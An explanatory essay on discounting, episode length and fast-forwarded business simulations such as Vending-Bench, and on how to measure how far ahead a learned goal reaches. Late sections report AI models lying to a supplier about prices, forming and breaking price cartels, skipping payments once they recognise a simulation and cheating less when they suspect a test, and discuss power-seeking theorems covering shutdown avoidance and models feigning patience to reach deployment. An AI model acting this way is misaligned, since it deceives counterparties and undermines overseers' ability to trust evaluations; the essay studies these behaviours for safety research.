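Researchers may also need to check their software. The standard version of the hopping task applied a time limit that the learning algorithm treated as a true end. Pardo and colleagues had to remove that limit and change the algorithm's code to make the task continue. Algorithms such as plain REINFORCE add up the rewards received and use no value estimate, so they cannot account for rewards after the cut-off and always treat it as the end.

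### When the agent can see a clock

If the task itself ends at the time limit, the best action often depends on how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state game. In the first state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or jump to the second, which earns 1 point. It can't leave the second state, and it loses 1 point on every later step. The best plan is to stay until the final step and then jump. An agent that can see how much time is left can learn this plan, but one that can't see it is unable to tell the final step from any other, so the best it can do in any game longer than one step is never to jump.

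In the same game, whether the agent should jump depends on how the training algorithm treats the cut-off. If the algorithm trained the agent as though the game continued, jumping would be worth 1 − γ/(1 − γ), which is negative whenever γ is above 1/2. For any such γ, the agent should never jump, even on the last step.

The hopping robot similarly learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit when its input included the remaining time and the limit counted as a true end of the episode. The jump gained distance, and the fall that followed was never scored. Pardo and colleagues call this a photo finish. In another of their tests, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Waiting moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash. Agents that could see the remaining time adjusted their risk-taking to the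 time and distance left, while agents that couldn't see it settled on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

To an agent without a clock, the time limit looks like a chance that the episode will stop at any moment. If the agent stays in one place for a whole episode of T steps, each step there seems to have a 1/T chance of being the last. A constant chance of stopping affects the best policy in the same way as a lower γ, so a hidden limit of 100 steps can act rather like an extra discount factor of 0.99. The match is imperfect because the apparent chance depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that always leaves its starting point at once never sees an episode end there.

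Hiding the clock also makes it harder to study high values of γ. On 19 standard robot-control tasks, Pardo and colleagues compared agents that could see the remaining time with agents that could not. With a γ of 0.99, the agents without a clock often kept up at first and then stopped improving. With a γ of 1, their training often broke down completely, because situations that looked the same had led to very different total rewards. A researcher who raised γ to 1 while hiding the clock might wrongly attribute the resulting failure to the long horizon.

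Agents can sometimes work out how much of an episode is left. If every episode has the same length, an agent with a memory can do this by counting its steps. A language model that can reread its earlier turns can count them too. The buyer in the produce business could also tell from the calendar how close the end of the quarter was. Researchers who want to hide the end from a language model would therefore have to remove the dates and also vary episode length at random.

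### OpenAI Five

The best-known case of raising γ during training is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, so an episode had about 20,000 steps.

In a mid-project report, OpenAI (2018) said it had gradually raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 in its latest training run. This lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds of game time to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI used, was half a second.

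Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the effective horizon rose from 60 seconds to 840 seconds (14 minutes) of game time during the ten-month run that led to the victory. They calculate the horizon as 0.133 seconds divided by (1 − γ). *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, which matches the 14-minute figure. The five-minute half-life from 2018 corresponds to an effective horizon of about seven and a half minutes, so the two reports are consistent.

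The discount factor set the horizon for most of the game, even when that horizon was 14 minutes. At the first move, a reward 20,000 steps away had about 4% of its full weight, and with the original γ of 0.998 it had almost none. The algorithm collected play in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, without waiting for games to finish. It relied on value estimates for what came afterwards, so the system could still learn from consequences many minutes away.

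Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by taking an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (a γ of 0.9993) and continuing its training with several different horizons. They began with a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Longer horizons led to more wins against the starting agent, up to the longest horizons they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller at the long end.

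This experiment tests γ directly, with continued training at 180 seconds as the comparison. It shows that the algorithm could use rewards several minutes away. But it measured wins, and an agent can win more often because it has become better at the game. Nobody offered the agents a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, so their goal horizons remain unknown.

A second training run suggests that the longest horizons may not have mattered much. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Its horizon rose from 180 to 360 seconds and never reached 840, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

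The system's style of play is also hard to interpret. The 2018 version gave up short-term gold for control of the map, which OpenAI took as a sign that it was optimizing over a long horizon. Early in the ten-month run, the system preferred large fights to gathering resources, and later it gathered resources when it was behind. Yet the final version still used its supplies and slow-to-recharge abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them. Many other things changed during the run, including the game's rules, the network's size and how much each character shared in its team's rewards. The agent also earned rewards for kills and for collecting resources, so a good plan could earn reward before the team won.

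### Why length matters most for language models

Language-model training usually leaves γ at 1 and gives a single reward at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on how to divide that reward among the model's actions. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, a score for how well that attempt did against others at the same task. The first token therefore has the same weight in the training update as the last, and the training horizon is as long as the attempt.

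Episode length varies widely. According to Zhang, a model may write about 500 tokens to solve an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard one. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take 10 to 100 turns or more and use hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

At these lengths, even a discount factor close to 1 can remove nearly all of the final reward's weight at the start of an attempt. With a γ of 0.999 per token, that weight would be essentially zero in a 131,000-token attempt. Keeping half the weight over that distance would require a γ of about 0.999995. If the algorithm discounted once per turn instead, a γ of 0.99 would leave about 53% of the weight at the first of 64 turns. A value of γ for a language model is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report whether it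 applies to tokens or to turns.

Without discounting, researchers can extend the training horizon by giving the model longer tasks, but the model then learns less about any single decision from each attempt. Zhang gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then acts correctly dozens of times. If the attempt fails, the algorithm penalizes the correct actions as much as the mistake. A model might therefore fail to learn about distant consequences, even though the formal training horizon includes them, because the feedback doesn't identify which actions caused them.

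If the only reward is for finishing the task, setting γ to 1 also removes the incentive to hurry, because a success on turn 100 is worth as much as one on turn 10. With a lower γ, the earlier success is worth more, so a model may learn to rush, which an experimenter could mistake for a lack of interest in the future.

### Discounting across episodes

A recent exception to undiscounted training is *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which uses separate discount factors within and between episodes. The model Qwen3-4B had up to three attempts at each task. The tasks included the puzzle games Sokoban and Minesweeper and a simulated online shop, Webshop. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and started again from the same position. A success earned 10 points and ended the series.

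As in the three-game training by Lin and colleagues, later attempts count towards the reward for earlier actions, but here they count for less. The cross-episode discount factor multiplies a reward's weight once for each attempt that passes before the reward arrives. At the default value of 0.6, a success on the second attempt adds 6 points to the return from the first, and a success on the third adds 3.6, ignoring discounting within attempts. The reflections are also trained on the rewards that follow them.

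Giving a model credit for later attempts makes it worthwhile for the model to explore early on. In Minesweeper, the model trained this way won on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best model trained on single episodes, but it won within three attempts 74.4% of the time, compared with 55.1%. The single-episode model had no notes from earlier attempts in this comparison. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory, its three-attempt rate rose only to 60.4%, so memory alone does not explain the difference.

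These success rates can show when the exploring model's lower chance of winning at once is worth accepting. Using the main Minesweeper results in the return formula, and ignoring discounting within attempts, gives the exploring model a higher total return when the cross-episode discount factor is above about 0.36. Below that, the model trained on single episodes does better. The best policy changes with the discount factor even though the tasks, rewards and episode length stay the same.

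Jiang and colleagues also trained models with different cross-episode discount factors. The models did best at Minesweeper with a high value, such as 0.9, and at Sokoban and Webshop with intermediate values, such as 0.6, so a longer training horizon did not always produce a more successful model. As with OpenAI Five, the comparison measured success at the task and did not test whether the models would give up something in one episode to do better in a much later one.

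### How a higher discount factor changes the best policy

A higher γ can make an agent act more patiently even if it has learned exactly the goal its designers intended. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point now to receive 2 points after 100 steps. With a γ of 0.99, the future reward is worth only 0.73 points now, so the agent should refuse. With a γ of 0.999, it is worth 1.81 points, so the agent should accept. If only 50 steps remain in the episode, the agent should refuse whatever γ is. When an experimenter raises γ and the agent starts to accept such trades, it is only doing what is optimal under the new training objective. To find out whether the agent's goal reaches further ahead than that objective, the experimenter would need to compare its choices with the best policy for that γ and episode length.

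Keeping options open can also become more valuable as γ rises. For example, suppose an agent can go left into a state where it must stay forever, or right into a corridor for one step, after which it chooses one of three states to stay in forever. Every state has its own reward, a random number between 0 and 1 that the agent knows in advance. Let L be the reward on the left, C the reward in the corridor and M the highest reward among the three final states. Going right is better when (1 − γ)C + γM is greater than L.

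When γ is 0, only the next state counts, so the agent is equally likely to prefer left or right. As γ approaches 1, the corridor hardly counts and the agent compares one permanent reward with the best of three, so it prefers right three times in four. For values in between, the probability that it prefers right is exactly 1/2 + γ/4. A wider choice makes it more likely that one of the available futures suits the agent's goal, even though the agent doesn't value choice for its own sake.

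*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results of this kind. It defines a state's power as how well an agent could do from that state onwards, averaged over a range of possible reward functions and adjusted for γ. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose between two such states has a power of 2/3.

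Their theorems apply to environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the full state and follows an optimal policy. In them, "most" reward functions refers to most rearrangements of any given reward function, where a rearrangement assigns the same rewards to different states. An action tends to be optimal if, for any reward function, it is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is.

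For every value of γ, the action with more available futures tends to be optimal if a strict symmetry holds. The futures after that action must include a copy of all the futures after the other, with the same timing but different states. The agent must also have no other way to reach those states from the fork. The corridor example lacks this symmetry, because the agent takes one step longer to settle on the right than on the left.

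A second theorem has looser requirements but applies only to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a γ of 1. It compares sets of states, or of repeating cycles of states, in which the agent can stay forever. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the agent's remaining long-run options, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The corridor example does meet these conditions.

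Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes available. So the optimal policy avoids being caught for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. The same reasoning applies to an agent that its operators can shut down, if the agent can never leave the shutdown state.

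For γ close enough to 1, Turner and colleagues prove only that an action which gives the agent strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so, not that power-seeking increases steadily with γ. They conjecture that optimal policies at γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is a detour and is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Designers also do not choose reward functions at random, so a result about most rearrangements of a reward function need not hold for the one they pick.

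Trained systems are also rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to a wider range of decision-making methods, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained policies, predicting that they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward function they were trained on. This prediction does not cover a system that has learned some other goal, which would need a separate argument based on that goal.

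If every episode ends in the same final state, all policies have the same average reward over unlimited time, so the theorem about average reward gives no basis for favouring one over another. Setting the discount factor γ to 1 in a 100-step episode therefore does not create the situation the theorem describes. The agent may still gain from keeping its options open early in the episode, but only while it has enough steps left to use them.

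## What fast-forwarding simulated time preserves

Episode length is counted in steps and the discount factor applies per step, but a step can cover any amount of time. In OpenAI Five, a step covered 0.133 seconds of a game, while in the produce business one step, a morning's work, covers a day. Researchers who want a training horizon of months can make each step cover more simulated time, or they can run the same steps faster. Either way, months of simulated business fit into an afternoon, but the two methods differ greatly in what a model has to learn.

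### Three clocks

Time can be measured in three ways when a model manages a simulated business. The first is the model's own activity, counted in decisions, messages or tokens. The second is the simulated calendar, which gives the date in the business. The third is real time, meaning how long the computers have been running.

In Vending-Bench 2, the year-long vending-machine test, simulated time corresponds only loosely to the number of messages or tokens. Andon Labs, which built the test, reports that a full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens over that year. A simulated day therefore averages 8 to 16 messages, or about 160,000 to 270,000 tokens, but a model can spend many messages haggling on one day and hardly any on the next. In a real shop, the same number of messages might cover an hour or a month.

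Carlsmith doubts that a model in training would think in calendar time, especially before it knows it is in training. If it needs a sense of time at all, he finds it plausible that the model would use a unit natural to its surroundings, such as simulated time steps, tokens, or passes through its own network. He calls this "model time". It can diverge from calendar time because training may pause and restart, a simulation may run at varying speeds, and a user may wait a long time before answering. One of his examples is a personal assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks or keystrokes because that is its limit in training. How many hours or days this limit corresponds to in calendar time is a separate question.

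Carlsmith takes this uncertainty about how a model measures time as a reason to expect more beyond-episode goals. The incentivized episode is a stretch of real calendar time, and a goal is within-episode only if it doesn't extend past the end of that stretch. If a model measures time in tokens, or has no clear idea of time while its goals are forming, there is no particular reason for its goals to stop there. Carlsmith offers this as a general sense, and he worries that his own emphasis on episodes makes them look like a more natural unit than they are.

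The mismatch could also go the other way. Suppose a model trained in a simulation that takes one real hour learns to care about results up to 90 decisions ahead. If it then makes one decision a day in a shop, that limit covers 90 days, or 2,160 times the length of the training episode. If it makes one decision a second in a trading system, the limit covers 90 seconds, much less than the training hour. Carlsmith's conclusion is strongest for fast-forwarded training, because a simulation built to save time will usually run faster than the business it imitates.

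Fast-forwarding also makes it easier for a goal to count as beyond-episode. Suppose a buyer cares, at the start of training, about profit 60 real days ahead. That goal falls within the incentivized episode if the buyer trains for a real quarter, but far outside it if the same quarter is simulated in an hour. Researchers who report that a goal outlasts training should therefore say whether they mean real or simulated time.

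### Ninety days, compressed in three ways

Suppose a model runs a simulated business for 90 days, making one decision each morning, and training uses a γ of 0.99 per decision. On the first morning, profit that arrives 90 days later has 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, of the weight of immediate profit. If researchers start by running this business in real time, they could then shorten the run by computing the same days faster, by merging several days into each decision, or by skipping the whole quarter with a line of text.

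| Version | Decisions in the quarter | γ per decision that keeps the original discounting | Weight of profit at the end if γ stays at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 90 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Same days, computed faster | 90 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Ten days per decision | 9 | 0.904 | 0.91 |
| "Three months later" | 1 | 0.405 | 0.99 |

Computing the days faster leaves the learning problem unchanged. Whether the computer waits a day or a second between mornings, the model sees the same records, makes the same 90 decisions and receives the same rewards in the same order. Forgetting is also unchanged, because a language model loses track of early events when too much text follows them, however long that takes. All of this holds only if the model can't see a real clock. If file dates show that "last week" was a minute ago, the model has information that a buyer in a real shop would never have.

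This method reduces waiting time but not computation, since the model still has to write every message. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, Bansal and colleagues' 64 training runs would cost between about $6,700 and $52,000 if each lasted a simulated year, and a thousand updates of 16 runs would cost at least about $1.7 million. Usage fees are a poor guide to training costs, but they suggest why researchers might want to merge days as well.

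### Merging ten days into one decision

If each decision covers ten days, the quarter takes nine decisions, and every delay shrinks tenfold when counted in steps. A reward that was 30 steps away is now three steps away. To keep the discounting per simulated day the same, researchers have to convert the discount factor:

new γ = (old γ)ᵏ

Here k is the number of old steps in each new one, so a γ of 0.99 per day becomes 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, per ten-day decision. If each day is instead split into 24 hourly decisions, k is 1/24 and γ becomes 0.99 to the power 1/24, or about 0.9996.

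If researchers forget the conversion and leave γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is still 100 decisions, but these now cover 1,000 simulated days instead of 100. A 90-day episode ends long before that horizon, so the sum of the weights rises only from about 60 simulated days to about 86.

The change can still reverse a choice. Suppose the buyer can give up 1 point today to gain 1.2 points in 30 days. With daily decisions, the later reward is worth 1.2 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.89 points, so the buyer should refuse. With ten-day decisions and the same γ, it is worth 1.2 × 0.99³, or about 1.16 points, so the buyer should accept. The buyer seems more patient only because the researchers lengthened the steps. Lowering γ to 0.904 for the ten-day steps brings the value back to about 0.89.

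Converting γ does not give an exact match if the program adds up the profit within each ten-day block without discounting. The tenth day then counts as much as the first, although under daily discounting it should count about 9% less. Researchers can correct this by discounting each day's profit within the block before adding.

No correction restores the decisions that fast-forwarding skips. If a large customer leaves on day 12, a buyer that orders every morning can cut its order on day 13, but one that orders every ten days has to wait until day 21. The two buyers therefore have different best plans. The ten-day buyer has to hold larger reserves and may be unable to sell produce that spoils in four days. Even with the same goal and discounting, the two could behave quite differently.

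Having fewer decisions also makes patience easier. A buyer that protects a customer for 30 days, at some cost, has to renew that choice 30 times if it decides daily and three times if it decides every ten days. If it has a 2% chance of giving up at each decision, it will last the full 30 days about 55% of the time with daily decisions and 94% with ten-day ones. A model that looks patient in the compressed version may simply have had fewer chances to give up.

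The length of a step also affects how well an algorithm learns. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) studied nearly continuous tasks, such as controlling a robot, in which the programmer chooses how often the agent acts. Standard deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, performed worse as the time steps became shorter. In principle, shorter steps should only help, because the agent can react sooner. The paper also presents an algorithm whose performance depended much less on step length.

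Suppose a quarter in the produce business is worth about 100 points, and a bad order loses 1 point a day until the next decision. A bad order is then worth 10 points less than a good one if decisions are ten days apart, but only 1 point less if they are daily, because the buyer can correct it the next morning. If the learner's estimates are off by 2 or 3 points, it can usually tell the orders apart in the ten-day version but often not in the daily one. A researcher comparing the results might conclude that ten-day training had made the buyer more far-sighted, when it had only made the buyer more competent.

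GRPO and similar methods for training language models do not estimate each action's value in this way, but they also provide less information about each decision when more decisions share one final reward.

### A quarter in one line of text

The easiest method is to write the delay into the text. The model makes a choice, and the next message begins "Three months later" and gives the profit. For the learning algorithm, this delay is one turn long. With a γ of 0.99 per turn, the later profit loses 1% of its weight, and matching the original discounting would take a γ of about 0.405 for that turn. The stated delay does not itself affect the reward. If the researchers changed "three months" to "three minutes" and kept the payoffs, training would favour patience just as much.

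The words may still matter to a language model, because it read a great deal about months before this training. It might at first treat a three-month wait in a story much as people do, but training on such stories can easily teach it not to. If the reward equals the number of coins received and waiting doesn't reduce it, the model gets the most reward by always taking the larger pile, whether the stated wait is three months or three centuries. Its goals would then seem to reach indefinitely far ahead, although no delay in its training lasted longer than one turn.

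Researchers can make the stated delay matter, for example by making the business more likely to close before the payment arrives when the delay is longer. The model could then learn how stated time relates to reward, but it would still never have had to act, remember or wait during those months.

### What survives the compression

Compression can preserve the trade-off between now and later inside the simulation. If researchers convert γ and keep the same causes and effects, giving up a simulated dollar in March for two in May remains as good or bad a deal as before. Researchers can then study whether a learner comes to weigh now against later the way its training does. The events between March and May are harder to preserve.

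Running the simulation faster keeps every decision between a choice and its result, merging days removes most of them, and skipping ahead with a line of text removes them all. These methods affect forgetting in the same way, because it depends on how much text separates the choice from its result. Epoch AI describes a run of Vending-Bench 2 as spanning many millions of tokens, and Andon Labs gives the models tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A model may have to rely on those notes to follow a plan that takes a simulated year. In a two-turn story, the model can reread its choice when the result arrives.

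Real months also bring interruptions, such as power cuts, changed instructions and new software. A company that has an AI system run a business for a year may well replace the underlying model partway through. But in Vending-Bench 2 the same model runs the business all year, and the run ends early only if the model cannot pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. This matters because the arguments about scheming concern what a model does when it expects developers to retrain or replace it. A simulated year without that prospect gives the model no reason, within the story, to protect its goals.

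Fast-forwarded simulations often lack oversight too. Over a real quarter, an owner can check the accounts every week, ask about an odd purchase and change the rules. Nobody does this in a fast-forwarded quarter unless the researchers write an overseer into the program. In its instructions for Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs instead warns the model to expect no help or support from the company that employs it.

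Finally, a simulated action has only the consequences that the programmers included. On day 200 of one run, Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5 giving a new supplier a false list of its previous distributor's prices, made by multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. Real suppliers may talk to one another, so such a lie could damage a business months later. If simulated suppliers never share information, a model trained among them could learn that lying to suppliers does the business no long-term harm, however many simulated years the training covered.

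### After the last simulated day

Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the simulation ends, because nothing that happens later can affect an update. This is true whether the simulation takes an hour or a full quarter to run. If a model trained on simulated quarters turns out to care about the next decade, it must have generalized from what it learned to situations outside its training.

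However, compression can remove some of the pressure against long-range goals. Carlsmith notes that training penalizes such goals whenever they lead the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. In his example, training would penalize a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century.

For this to work, the model needs ways to make such a sacrifice, and a simulation offers only the ways its programmers included. A simulated buyer can restock on the last evening for a day that won't be simulated, and lose money if leftover stock counts for nothing, but it cannot sign a ten-year lease if the program has no leases. If a simulation offers few such opportunities, a long-range goal may go through training without ever lowering the model's reward. Researchers could add opportunities by continuing the simulation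 past the scored period and letting the model invest in the unscored days.

The instructions can also set the horizon. In the prompt for Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the model that only its bank balance after one year matters and that unrealized profits do not count. A model that lets its vending machine run empty in the last week may just be following those instructions, in which case its behaviour doesn't show how far ahead a learned goal would reach without the deadline.

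### A closed world and a forecast

Vending-Bench 2 and the produce business, including their customers, exist only in software. The final profit the simulator computes is therefore the true profit, because it isn't an estimate of what some real business would earn.

A company could use very similar software to forecast real profits. The model would propose prices for the company's real shops, the simulator would estimate their profit over the next 90 days, and the training reward would depend on that estimate. Those 90 days would come after the training update, so the reward would be based on predicted consequences.

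A model that cares about the closed world's profit on day 90 has a within-episode goal, while one that cares about real profit 90 days from now has a beyond-episode goal. The code, the numbers and even the updates could be identical in both cases.

A forecast can also be wrong. If the simulator overestimates how many customers will accept a price rise, training rewards price rises that would fail in the real shops. The model might come to care about the shops or about whatever raises the simulator's estimate, and a high score would not show which. A closed world is better for studying horizons because researchers know exactly when its consequences end, but a concern for simulated customers may not carry over to real ones.

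### Simulated years in practice

Vending-Bench 2 shows how detailed a long simulation can now be. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by e-mail, stocks the machine and sets prices, while sales vary with the weekday, season, weather and price. The second version added suppliers who exploit the model, late deliveries, trusted suppliers who go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Some of these changes make foresight more valuable, because a model that relies on a single supplier may have nothing to sell months later if that supplier closes.

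The latest scores come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Gemini 4 Carbon finished the simulated year with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, while Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. In September 2026, Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the best scores over time and found that they rose by $822 a month. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what the leading model earned.

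These scores measure how well a model runs a business over a simulated year. Andon Labs designed the test to find out whether models can stay coherent for that long, and it reports that the best ones keep using their tools at a steady rate and find good prices. The prompt supplies both the goal and the deadline, so a high balance does not show that training has given the model a goal that reaches a year ahead.

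Andon Labs presents Vending-Bench 2 as a test and describes no training on it. Bansal and colleagues trained a model in their simulated wholesaler, but always with the same daily calendar, so their work cannot show how the calendar's speed affects a learned goal.

Competition between models adds another kind of delayed consequence in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail one another. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to keep prices high works only if everyone passes up the quick profit from undercutting. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about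 thirty times.

These differences may not reflect patience. A model may break an agreement because later profits matter little to it or because it never intended to keep it, and a model may refuse to join because it considers price-fixing wrong. Researchers would have to vary the payoffs or the time remaining in the arena to tell these explanations apart.

Real businesses include everything a simulation leaves out, but they run in real time. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 operate a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, managing stock and setting prices for real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and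 that all 15 had lost money by the end of the 77 hours.

Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, after spending only $65 per business on advertising. A time limit of about three days favours a model that spends little, because advertising costs money immediately and may bring in customers only later. The ranking could differ after a year, but real businesses can't be fast-forwarded, so testing this would take a full year.

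### When the model recognizes the simulation

A model that recognizes a simulated calendar may not treat it like a real one. According to 新智元, which relays a post by Andon Labs, Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. This was partly right, since Andon Labs' public description of the test mentions suppliers who go out of business and customers who demand refunds. The model placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this reluctance to take risks.

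An earlier version, Fable 5, became less careful when it recognized the simulation. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs quotes its reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers "are part of the simulation anyway". Yet it still had some limits, and refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to elicit it. Researchers cannot assume that recognizing a simulation always changes behaviour in the same direction.

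Recent models often suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and a judge rated the evidence. The evidence reached the threshold in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models.

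As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this directly on a task built to tempt models into cheating, adding a line to the start of some prompts that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it rests on a couple of days' work and a single environment. Still, it suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behaviour much more in one version than in the version before.

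When a model recognizes that it is in a simulation, its choices over simulated months are weaker evidence of how it would weigh real ones. Suppose a model gives up $100 in a simulated shop to receive $150 three months later. The choice is evidence of how it weighs a three-month delay if it believes the shop is real. But if it knows that the months will pass in about a thousand messages, as they would at the pace of Vending-Bench 2, it may only want a high final balance. A model that cared about nothing beyond the current run would make the same choice.

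A model with goals in the real world might also choose patiently because it expects patient models to pass the test and reach deployment. Its goal horizon could then be years long, and its willingness to wait three simulated months would not reveal this. Researchers may not be able to find out by reading its reasoning either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports from the institute's pre-deployment testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

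A model's recognition that it is in a simulation can affect training as well as testing. Training reinforces what the model does in the simulation, so if the model treats simulated businesses as a kind of game, it may become patient in games without changing how it runs real businesses. A dose-response study could then find that longer simulated periods strongly affect simulated choices but have no effect on real ones.

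Small agents in grid worlds avoid the problem because they have no representation of a real calendar to compare with the simulated one. Their "months", however, are only steps. With language models, researchers could adapt peralice's comparison and offer the same trade-offs with and without a line stating that the shop is simulated. If the line changes how long the model will wait, its simulated choices are a poor guide to real ones. If it changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have treated the shop as simulated even without the line.

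## How to measure the horizon of a learned goal

Researchers can mistake ability, persistence or stated patience, which are easier to observe than the goal horizon itself, for a long horizon. An AI buyer could run its simulated business well for a year, keep restocking through every setback and describe itself as patient, yet care only about the next few days.

Vending-Bench 2 measures ability, which is what a model can do over a long task if it tries. Persistence is how long a behaviour continues. The one-legged robot in the time-limit experiments hopped for a million steps, although its effective horizon was only 100.

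A model's stated patience is how it answers questions about waiting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that favoured the future and prompts that favoured the present. Future-oriented prompts led two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, to choose the later options. Prompting doesn't change the trained network, so an answer that changes with the prompt is weak evidence about a goal learned in training.

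A system's goal horizon is visible only when the system gives up reward now for a later result without being instructed to.

### The switching delay

The simplest choice of this kind is between a small reward now and a larger one later. The switching delay is the longest delay for which a system still prefers the larger reward. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a general rule for such choices, which they apply to animals, people and trained agents alike. It is worth waiting if the later reward exceeds the earlier one by a larger factor than discounting removes during the delay. With 1 coin now, m coins after d steps and a discount factor of γ, an agent should wait if

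m × γᵈ > 1

Taking logarithms gives the switching delay:

d = ln(m) / −ln(γ)

For 3 coins, this is about 109 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,098 steps when γ is 0.999.

A switching delay of 109 steps does not prove that an agent discounts at 0.99, because other kinds of agent could switch at the same point. One might count all coins equally up to a fixed limit and ignore everything later. Another might discount hyperbolically, as people often do. *LLM economicus?*, a 2024 study of language models' economic choices, uses the standard hyperbolic formula, in which a reward of x after a delay of d is worth x/(1 + kd), and a higher k means less patience. Under this formula, the switching delay is (m − 1)/k.

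Different offers separate these agents, even when all three switch at 109 steps for 3 coins:

| Coins offered later, against 1 now | Discount factor of 0.99 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.0183 | Fixed limit of 109 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 steps | 55 steps | 109 steps |
| 3 | 109 steps | 109 steps | 109 steps |
| 9 | 219 steps | 437 steps | 109 steps |
| 100 | 458 steps | 5,410 steps | 109 steps |

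The calculation assumes that 3 coins are worth three times as much to the agent as 1. If they are worth only 1.5 times as much, an agent with a γ of 0.99 will switch after 40 steps and look less patient than it is. Researchers can test this assumption with a choice that involves no delay, such as 1 coin for certain against a one-in-three chance of 3 coins.

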